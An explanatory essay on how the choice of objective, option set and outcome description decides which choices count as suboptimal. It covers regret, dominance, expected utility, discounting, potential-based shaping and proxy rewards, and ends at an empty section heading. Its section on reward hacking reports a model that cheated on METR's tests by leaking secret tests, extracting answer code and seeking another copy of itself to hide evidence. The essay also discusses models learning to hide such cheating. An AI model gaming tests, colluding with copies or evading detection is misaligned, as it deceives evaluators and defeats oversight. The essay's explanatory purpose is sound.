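# How the Definition of an Objective Decides Which Choices Count as Suboptimal

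## What makes a choice suboptimal

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, a choice is suboptimal when the agent could have taken a higher-ranked option. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. The word has much the same meaning in economics, engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards.

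Whether a choice is suboptimal depends on the objective, the available options, and the description of outcomes, and the question has no answer until all three are specified. The objective is the rule that ranks options or their outcomes. The available options are those the agent could in fact have taken. The description of outcomes matters because a ranking can only reflect features that the description includes. Changing any of the three can turn a wasteful choice into a sensible one, even though the agent does exactly what it did before.

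### Four delivery routes

A courier has to take a parcel across town and can choose among four routes. Each route has a score for speed and a score for safety, and higher is better on both.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Regret if only speed counts | Regret if only safety counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

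An available option is optimal if it ranks at least as high as every other available option, so several options can be optimal if they tie. If speed alone counts, Fast is optimal and the other three options are suboptimal. Regret measures how suboptimal a choice is. It equals the best score attainable under the objective minus the score of the chosen option, which gives 5 for Middle, 6 for Detour and 9 for Safe. If safety alone counts instead, Safe becomes optimal and the regret for Fast rises from 0 to 9.

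If both criteria count but how much speed is worth how much safety is left open, most pairs of routes involve a trade-off. Fast, for example, beats Middle on speed but loses to it on safety. The only exception is Middle and Detour. Middle beats Detour 5 to 4 on both criteria, so it is better at any exchange rate between speed and safety. An option is dominated when some available alternative beats it on at least one criterion and matches or beats it on all the others. Middle therefore dominates Detour, and none of the other routes is dominated.

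An option can be suboptimal without being dominated. With speed as the objective, Safe does worse than Detour, yet no route dominates Safe. Calling Safe a bad choice requires knowing that the courier cares much more about speed than about safety, while calling Detour a bad choice requires knowing only that she would like more of each. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey of decisions with several criteria, states that under any scoring rule that rises with every criterion, a dominated option never scores higher than the option that dominates it. This is why economists rely on dominance when they know little about the people they study. As Cheng and Börgers (2023) observe in *Dominance and Optimality*, the prediction that rational agents avoid dominated options holds whatever their beliefs or attitudes to risk.

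An option can be dominated and still be optimal under an objective that ignores one of the criteria. Suppose a fifth route has a speed of 10 and a safety score of 0. Fast dominates it (or "Pareto dominates" it) because Fast is equally fast and safer, but an objective that counts only speed ranks both routes as optimal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls an option like this weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better in every criterion at once, though one may be better in some criteria and no worse in the others.

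The set of options matters just as much. If roadworks close Middle, Detour stops being dominated even though its own scores stay the same, because neither Fast nor Safe beats it on both. If roadworks close Fast instead, and only speed counts, Middle becomes optimal and its regret falls from 5 to 0.

Whether Middle is dominated also depends on whether the courier may toss a coin. Suppose she takes Fast on heads and Safe on tails. Over many deliveries, her speed and safety each average 5.5, which is better than Middle on both counts. None of the other routes dominates Middle on its own, but the coin toss does if averages are what count. Cheng and Börgers include such mixtures in their definition of dominance. They need to, because an option that no single alternative dominates may still not be the best choice in any situation. With mixtures included, they prove that, under certain mathematical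 conditions, every undominated option is optimal in some situation. Whether averages *should* be what counts is a separate question, since no single delivery by coin toss is both fairly fast and fairly safe.

Whether a choice is suboptimal also depends on how its outcomes are described. Suppose the residents complain about noise, someone adds a score for quietness, and Detour turns out to be the quietest of the four. Middle still beats Detour on speed and safety but now loses on quietness, so Detour is no longer dominated. The old table did not record noise, so no objective could use it to favour Detour for its quietness. Even with the new score, quietness affects the ranking only if the objective gives it some weight. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the standard that the theory usually assumes, which is that a final outcome is a description of the world that includes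 everything the agent cares about.

### Preferences, and what happens without scores

The routes came with numbers attached, but decision theorists usually start with a preference relation, which records how the agent compares options two at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes weak preference as basic, meaning that the agent regards B as at least as good as A. The agent strictly prefers B if it does not also regard A as at least as good as B, and is indifferent between them if it does.

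A utility function assigns numbers to options, with a higher number for a preferred option and equal numbers for options between which the agent is indifferent. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, C is at least as good as A. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300.

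Measuring regret requires a scale on which differences between scores are meaningful, as well as a ranking of the routes. Squaring the speed scores keeps the routes in the same order but changes the regrets to 75 for Middle, 84 for Detour and 99 for Safe. Safe's regret was nearly twice Middle's on the old scale but is only about a third larger on the new one.

An optimal option ranks at least as high as every other, so there may be none if the agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that it cannot compare some pair of options. A weaker standard is that an option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it, even if the agent cannot compare it with all of them. Suppose the courier prefers one route to another only when the first dominates the second. Fast, Middle and Safe are then all maximal but not optimal, and Detour is neither. When preferences are complete,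 every maximal option is also optimal, because if the agent prefers nothing to Fast and can compare Fast with everything, then Fast is at least as good as everything.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives a practical reason to take the weaker standard seriously: people often have to choose even if they haven't finished judging their options. If a courier at a junction has a van behind her and picks a road, it would be odd to call her choice a mistake merely because she hadn't settled how speed compares with safety. Gustafsson uses the same standard under the name Maximization Rule, which permits any option as long as the agent prefers no feasible alternative to it.

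Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition treat preference as only what an agent chooses or is disposed to choose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, preferences are then automatically complete, provided the agent always has to choose something. But this view makes choices hard to criticise, because a single choice can hardly go against a preference that it defines. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a judgement that helps to explain choice, which means an agent can choose badly by its own standards.

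### Choice under risk

So far, each option has led to one known outcome. Usually an agent knows only what might happen, and the standard way to lay out the problem is a table. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat. Each row is an action (move onto the boat or stay in the home town), each column is a state of the world outside the person's control (the boat is seaworthy or it is not), and each cell gives the outcome of that action in that state.

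Suppose only speed counts for the courier, and the Fast route crosses a bridge that is sometimes shut. Fast scores 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is shut, while Middle scores 5 either way. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the bridge is open with probability 0.4, and the speed scores serve as utilities, Fast has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Middle has an expected utility of 5, so it is the better choice. Fast becomes the better choice when the probability that the bridge is open is above 0.5.

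The utilities need not equal the raw scores. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a sure 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, but many sensible people would still take the sure 5. A utility function that flattens out as the amount grows can represent their caution. If utility is the square root of the amount, the sure 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

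Why average at all? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield each of several prizes with a known probability, and four conditions on those preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
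- Independence: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still does when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- Continuity: if one prize lies between a worse and a better one, some gamble between the worse and the better is exactly as good as the middle prize.

Their theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with scales of temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how one could find the numbers for a traveller who likes holidays in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, and the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance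 of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would get 4. Differences between utilities, and therefore regrets, are four times as large on the second scale, but the ratio of one regret to another is the same, so the utility function provides the scale that regret lacked.

The theorem does not restrict the content of the utility function. An agent that satisfies the four conditions may want money, safety, or as many detours as possible. The agent also does not have to calculate anything, as long as its preferences meet those conditions.

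Not everyone accepts the conditions. Continuity looks doubtful to people who would refuse any gamble that risked their life for ten dollars, although the encyclopedia notes that the same people would presumably cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The economist Maurice Allais raised a more famous difficulty with independence in 1953. It can be shown with lotteries that each draw one ticket from a hundred. In the first choice, a person can take $2,400 for certain or enter a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. In the second choice, 34 tickets pay $2,400 in one lottery, 33 tickets pay $2,500 in the other, and the rest pay nothing. Many of the same people choose the $2,500 lottery.

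No utility function fits both answers. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Taking the certain $2,400 implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 exceeds 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, once the 66 tickets common to both options cancel. Taking the $2,500 lottery in the other choice implies the reverse. By the standard of expected utility, at least one of the two choices is therefore suboptimal, but we can't tell which from the two answers alone. People who answer this way often see no error in either choice, and some theorists agree with them and reject Independence. The best-known argument that an agent should satisfy the conditions anyway uses money pumps, series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with less than it could have kept.

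### Choice over time

Many decisions come in long sequences, where each step changes what the agent can do next. Reinforcement learning represents them with a Markov decision process, which Skalse and Abate define in the usual way. At every step the world is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, and a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state. A *reward* function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Researchers call this Markov reward because it depends only on the latest step. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action.

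The rewards along one run add up to its *return*, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its average return, given where the agent starts and how the world responds. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

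The discount factor is part of the objective, so changing it can change which choices are suboptimal. Suppose the courier can deliver one parcel at once for a reward of 5, or spend two steps loading the van, earning nothing, and then collect a reward of 8. With γ at 0.9, the later reward counts as 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, so loading is optimal and delivering at once carries a regret of 1.48. With the same rewards but γ at 0.7, the later reward counts as only 3.92, so delivering at once is optimal.

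The example also shows why it is risky to judge a step by itself. Loading earns less than delivering at that moment, but it is still the right choice with the higher discount factor. The model ranks whole policies, so an observer who sees one unrewarded step cannot tell whether it is wasted or helps earn a later reward without knowing what follows it.

Computing the optimal policy is often infeasible. Skalse and Abate give robotics as an example where this is typically the case. The machine will probably end up with a suboptimal policy, so a designer has reason to care how an objective ranks the suboptimal policies as well as which policy it ranks first.

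### Bad choices, missing information and limited time

A delivery that goes wrong does not prove that the courier chose badly. In the bridge example, the bridge is open with probability 0.4. Suppose she takes Middle, scores 5, and later learns that the bridge was open all day, so Fast would have scored 10. Her choice was still optimal given what she knew. Her regret of 5 against the best route in hindsight measures the points she lost by not knowing the bridge was open. If she had taken Fast on the same information and got across, the delivery would have gone well, but the choice would still have been suboptimal.

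Whether a choice is optimal can depend on whose probabilities go into the average. Expected utility theorists often read probability as the agent's own degree of belief, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, the mathematics also allows it to be read as objective chance. If a courier is 90 per cent sure that the bridge is open, but the real chance is 40 per cent, taking Fast is optimal by her beliefs but not by the real chances. Her ranking of outcomes is fine, but her belief about the bridge is wrong, so better information would help her more than a new objective. Gustafsson draws a similar distinction for agents who lose money in a series of trades, since losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality.

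Staying ignorant can be a poor choice, though, when the agent could have found out. Suppose the courier can ring the bridge keeper first. She would then take Fast on the 40 per cent of days when the bridge is open and Middle on the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which is 2 points more than she averages without the call. If ringing takes no points off her score, setting off without ringing is suboptimal by her own objective. If it takes off 3 points, she does better not to ring. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result for the first case in 1967. He showed that an agent that maximises expected utility will always seek evidence that may bear on its decision when gathering it doesn't itself reduce utility.

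A different fault lies in the objective, the rule used to rank the routes. A courier whose employer rewards only speed takes Fast every day, with its safety score of 1, and one day has an accident. Her choice was optimal under the objective she was given. More careful thought would not have changed it, and neither would more information, unless she had known in advance that an accident would delay her.

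An agent can also have every relevant fact but too little computing time to find the best choice. With twenty parcels to drop off, the courier can visit the addresses in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 77 years to finish. Better methods are much faster, but on large enough problems an agent often has to stop at a decent route without knowing whether a shorter one exists. That route may well be suboptimal if the objective counts only length, but stopping there may be the best thing the agent could have done if the objective also penalizes time spent searching.

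## When two objectives agree on the best choice

Two different objectives can have the same best option. If only speed counts, the courier's routes score 10 for Fast, 5 for Middle, 4 for Detour and 1 for Safe. Suppose a colleague gives 10 to Fast, 5 to Safe, 4 to Detour and 1 to Middle. Fast is best on both scores, although they rank the other three routes in opposite orders. While Fast is open, nobody could tell from the courier's choices which score she goes by. If roadworks close it, Middle is best for speed and Safe is best on the colleague's score, and each has a regret of 4 on the other score.

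Some changes to an objective are harmless whatever the options are, but others are harmless only while the available options and the odds stay the same and the agent chooses the best option.

### Changes of scale

An agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices if every utility u becomes a × u + b, where a is positive and b is any constant. An option that averaged E now averages a × E + b, so the order of the options stays the same. In the bridge example, doubling every score and adding 3 moves Fast's average from 4 to 11 and Middle's from 5 to 13, so Middle is still better. A negative multiplier would reverse the ranking.

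Adding a constant takes more care when rewards arrive step by step. With a discount factor of 0.9, loading the van for two steps and then collecting 8 is worth 6.48 to the courier, while delivering one parcel immediately is worth 5. If her employer deducts 1 point at every step forever, whatever she does, the deductions total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under either plan, so loading is still better by 1.48.

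But if the deductions stop once she has delivered, delivering at once becomes the better plan. It gives 5 − 1 = 4, while loading first gives −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (8 − 1) = 3.77. The ranking changes because loading first takes more steps, and each step carries the same deduction.

### Bonuses for progress

A program that learns from rewards may have to act for a long time before it receives any reward. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. The program may then learn to collect these smaller rewards and neglect the task.

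*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives the standard example, a program meant to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When the researchers rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in circles. If each metre closer to the goal earns 1 point and riding away loses none, a circle that takes the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 points. The program can keep earning points by circling, but would stop earning them once it reached the goal.

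Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The designer first assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any rough measure of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

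γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see why this leaves the best policy alone, follow a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and discount each bonus as the return requires:

- The bonus at the start is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- One step later it is γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), which equals γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- Two steps later it is γ² × (γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)), which equals γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

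When we add up the discounted bonuses, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the run continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero and the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which policy is best.

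The courier example shows this cancellation. Suppose the empty van has a potential of 0, the half-loaded van 4, the full van 6 and the finished job 0. With γ at 0.9, the first loading step now earns 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6, the second earns 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, and the delivery earns 8 + 0 − 6 = 2. The return is 3.6 + 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.81 × 2 = 6.48, the same as before. Delivering at once still earns 5. But a learner that loads the van fully now gets a positive reward from the first step instead of having to wait until the third.

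The bonus would reverse the choice if the finished job had a potential of 10 instead of zero and the run stopped there. Delivering at once would gain 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 14, while the three-step plan would gain 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, for a total of 13.77.

In the bicycle example, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding 10 metres away would then lose the reward gained by riding 10 metres closer, apart from discounting, so circling would bring no lasting benefit. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves, as a converse, that a reward change of any other form, except multiplication by a positive number, may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

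### How much of a reward function can change

The converse applies when the designer knows nothing about the environment. In a known environment, many more changes to the reward function are safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies these changes by what someone needs them to preserve. The paper mainly concerns programs that infer a reward function from human behaviour. Such programs can't distinguish between two reward functions that lead to exactly the same behaviour, however much of it they observe.

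| What has to stay the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The choice probabilities of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average for each action |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; multiplying by a positive number; any change to steps that can never occur |
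| The set of optimal policies | Any change after which the same actions are best in each state, once later rewards are included |

A new reward R₂ keeps the same optimal policies exactly when we can assign each state s a number Ψ(s) such that the average of R₂ + γΨ(next state) equals Ψ(s) for the actions that were optimal before and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. Ψ(s) is then the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards under R₂. For the four routes, where everything ends after one choice, the condition requires only that Fast score higher than the rest. The colleague's score meets this condition, even though it reverses the order of the other three routes.

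If an agent sometimes errs, fewer changes to its objective leave its behaviour the same. A common model is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value. In the simplest version of the model, an agent choosing between delivering at once, worth 5, and loading, worth 6.48, picks loading about 81 per cent of the time. If we double every reward, the gap grows from 1.48 to 2.96 and the figure rises to about 95 per cent. A perfect maximiser would pick loading every time in both cases. An agent's mistakes can therefore reveal how much it cares about one difference compared with another, which flawless behaviour would hide.

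Moving reward between possible next states is guaranteed to preserve the best choice only while the odds of reaching those states stay the same. When the bridge is open 40 per cent of the time, Fast's scores of 10 for an open bridge and 0 for a shut one average 4. Scores of 1 and 6 would also average 4, so Middle, with its sure 5, is better either way. Then the town repairs the bridge, and it is open 90 per cent of the time. Fast now averages 9 on the original scores, which makes it the best route, but only 1.5 on the altered ones, which makes it much worse than Middle. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function learned in one environment, from data that cannot reveal such changes in reward, may be almost arbitrary in another environment wherever the odds differ.

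They also point out that real learning algorithms often fail to find the optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the set of best ones. The colleague's score would be a poor substitute for speed if the courier often ended up with her second choice.

### Changes that reverse the choice

An increasing transformation of the scores, such as a square root, keeps the order of sure outcomes but can reverse a choice under risk. For example, an even chance of 11 or nothing has a higher average than a sure 5, but a lower average once square roots are taken. The square root still ranks 11 above 5, but it shrinks the step from 5 to 11 relative to the step from 0 to 5.

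A less curved utility function can also make the sure 5 the better choice. If utility is the amount raised to some power, the two options tie when the power is about 0.88. The gamble is better at higher powers, and the sure 5 is better at lower ones. An observer who knows only that the agent prefers more to less therefore cannot tell which choice is suboptimal.

Transforming the reward at each step can reverse a choice even when nothing is random, because the agent adds up its rewards. Suppose the courier can make either two deliveries worth 3 each, one step apart, or a single delivery worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the pair is worth 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 and is the better plan. Squaring the rewards preserves their order and leaves zero at zero, but the pair is now worth 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 and the single delivery is worth 25, so the single delivery becomes the better plan.

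The discount factor γ can also change which choice is best. Compare a reward of 1 now with a reward of 2 three steps later. The later reward is worth 2γ³ now, so waiting is best only if 2γ³ is more than 1, or γ is above about 0.79. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.46, and an agent that takes the 1 has a regret of 0.46. At γ = 0.7, waiting is worth 0.69, and an agent that waits has a regret of 0.31.

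The discount factor needed to justify waiting for a doubled reward rises with the delay, from about 0.93 for ten steps to 0.993 for a hundred. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will wait up to 68 steps to double its reward, but not 69. Because of this one objective, an observer might call the agent patient after seeing it wait 50 steps for a doubled reward, or short-sighted after seeing it turn down one 100 steps away.

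### When thinking has a cost

An objective that subtracts points for computing time can rank a rough answer above an exact one. Suppose a quick method plans the courier's round in 1 second and the result is worth 6 points, while a slower method takes 5 seconds and finds a round worth 7. If computing time isn't counted, the slower method is best. If each second subtracts half a point, the quick method scores 5.5 and the slower one 4.5. The two tie when each second subtracts a quarter of a point.

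In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this idea precise. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action that maximises its expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. They observe that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time and the world keeps changing in the meantime. A chess program that searched every line to the end would lose on time long before it found the right move.

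They propose *bounded optimality* as a standard that a real machine can meet. Let M be a machine, L the set of all programs that it can run, and V(l, M, E) the average utility that program l achieves on M across the environments E that the designer expects. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every l in L

which means the program in L with the highest average utility. The perfectly rational agent solves the same problem without the machine. It maximises over every conceivable way of responding to what it perceives, including ways that no program could carry out in time. The utility function is identical in the two definitions, and only the set of available options differs. The best chess program for a small computer may have a large regret compared with perfect play and no regret at all compared with the other programs that fit on that computer.

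A single poor move therefore does not show that the program is suboptimal. Another program might find the better move in that position but do worse over the whole range of games. The agent cannot avoid the problem by first working out how long to think, because that also takes time. Russell and Subramanian deal with this by judging the program as a whole, since the program is what a designer can choose.

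They give an example with three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and produces an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. With a known deadline of 10 seconds, the best program is the 7-second rule. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, it is the 5-second rule. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the agent must then act on the best answer it has, the 7-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second rule averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three in order also averages 0.25, because the agent has an answer of quality 0.2 ready if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds. Changing only the timing of the deadline therefore makes the 7-second rule the wrong one to run by itself, even though it gives the best answers.

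### The written objective and the intended one

The changes to the objective so far have been deliberate, but a designer often writes down one objective while wanting another. Suppose the courier's employer pays her by speed but wants speed plus twice safety. Fast earns her the most pay, so it has a regret of 0 on the written objective. On the intended objective, Fast scores 12 and Safe scores 21, so Fast has a regret of 9.

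A *proxy* is a written reward that stands in for the true one, and *reward hacking* occurs when pursuing the proxy leads to poor results by the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead spun in circles collecting bonus items. They try to determine when a proxy is safe to optimise.

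They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of the policies under consideration in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise the reward functions are *unhackable*, and a change of policy that is an improvement under one is never a loss under the other. A pair is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if both functions rank all the policies identically, or if one function is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

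A robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen illustrates the definition. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A plan that scores higher on the proxy includes at least one more of the two rooms the proxy rewards, so the other plan can at most tie with it on the true reward by adding the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2).

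Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value is just as sensitive to the exact numbers. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each room, while the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. This pair of objectives is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the pair becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but have a lower true value (2.5 against 3).

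These results hold when the robot has only eight possible plans. The main theorem covers richer sets of policies, which contain at least one policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. In a finite environment with Markov rewards, two reward functions can be unhackable on such a set only if one is trivial on it or both rank all its policies identically.

The two-room proxy, which was safe in the earlier example, shows why. Compare a robot that always cleans the attic and the bedroom with one that always cleans the bedroom and the kitchen and cleans the attic 95 per cent of the time. The proxy favours the first robot, which scores 2 against the second's 1.95. But the second is far better under the true reward, scoring 2.95 against 2. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy earns it, so a small loss on one item can always be weighed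 against a large gain on another. Unless the two reward functions rank every such trade-off the same way, some change to the policy raises one total and lowers the other.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove it for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy value, however small, and the two robots above are only 0.05 apart. It also holds for policies that are nearly free of randomness. But for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it and does not rank the policies identically, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

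The cleaning robot also shows that two objectives can share a best choice but disagree about which choices are suboptimal. Cleaning all three rooms is optimal under both the true reward and the two-room proxy. But a robot that never enters the kitchen has a regret of 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

The theorem guarantees that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that an agent will find it. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would score badly on dishes and very well on almost any other objective, but designers don't need to guard against that. The paper calls its definition "arguably too strict".

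A later definition sets stricter conditions for calling a proxy hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a 2024 proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to compare the agent with a *reference policy*, such as the way people already do the job. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, which makes it a reasonable target. It is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy also earns less true reward than the reference policy.

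Suppose a delivery firm counts the parcels that its couriers mark as delivered. On 49 per cent of rounds, a courier marks one parcel and delivers it. On 50 per cent, she marks two and delivers both. On the remaining 1 per cent, she marks three and dumps them all in a ditch, which the firm would value at −5 if it knew. Marks and true value have a positive correlation of about 0.36, but only because dumping is rare. A courier who maximises marks would dump three parcels every time. Each round would then have a true value of −5, which is below the current average of 1.44, so the proxy is hackable in this sense too.

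Laidlaw's version is closer to what a designer wants to know, since it doesn't count disagreements that leave the agent no worse than the people it replaces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its corrected rewards are not hackable by this standard. The agent's regret can still be large, because it can do better than the reference policy and fall far short of the best performance possible under the true reward.

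Training experiments suggest that the danger arises in some settings but not all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward at first rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A designer who stopped checking before the collapse would have seen only the two objectives agreeing.

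### One set of runs, three scores

The gap between a written objective and an intended one can also make it hard to measure what a system can do. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks of varying length and estimates its *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

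METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

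A small example shows how much the treatment of such runs can matter. Suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length ten times, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheats. If the cheats count as failures, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If they count as successes, the figure is 80 per cent, and if we throw them out, it is 67 per cent. Tasks of this length are then too hard for the model by the 50 per cent standard on one rule and within its reach on the other two. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol spread even further:

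| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours would be nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. 270 hours is also far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise, and it is why the interval is so wide.

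METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

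The three figures measure different things. Counting cheats as failures measures how often the model solved a task within the rules, which understates its ability if it could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often it got the result the test checks for, by any means. A more careful version of the same analysis would not settle which figure is right, because it would still lack honest attempts by the model at the tasks it cheated on.

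METR's usual rule also gives a detected cheat and an honest failure the same score. An agent whose only objective was that score would lose nothing by cheating on a task it expected to fail, and would gain whenever the cheating went undetected. This does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was pursuing the score. METR studied a finished model, and it believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

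Rewarding a model for fewer detected cheats could open the same gap again, since the count falls if the model stops cheating or gets better at hiding it. METR found it reassuring that this model's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of it, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR says it could become more concerned, because they may have learned to evade detection. To tell whether a model had stopped cheating or learned to hide it, outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they do not get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

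## How the description of outcomes changes what counts as optimal

A courier works a morning round and an afternoon round every day and takes either the bike or the van on each. The town allows her at most one van trip a day, so her employer accepts any combination except two van rounds. Whichever vehicles she takes, by evening she has delivered every parcel and both vehicles are back in the depot.

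An objective that depends only on the final state, meaning how things stand in the evening, ranks all four kinds of day equally, so none of them is suboptimal. An objective that depends on the whole history of the day can rank the double van day below the other three. Markov reward, which scores one round at a time, can't give the employer's verdict, even though it can take into account which vehicle she uses on each round.

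### Scoring one step at a time

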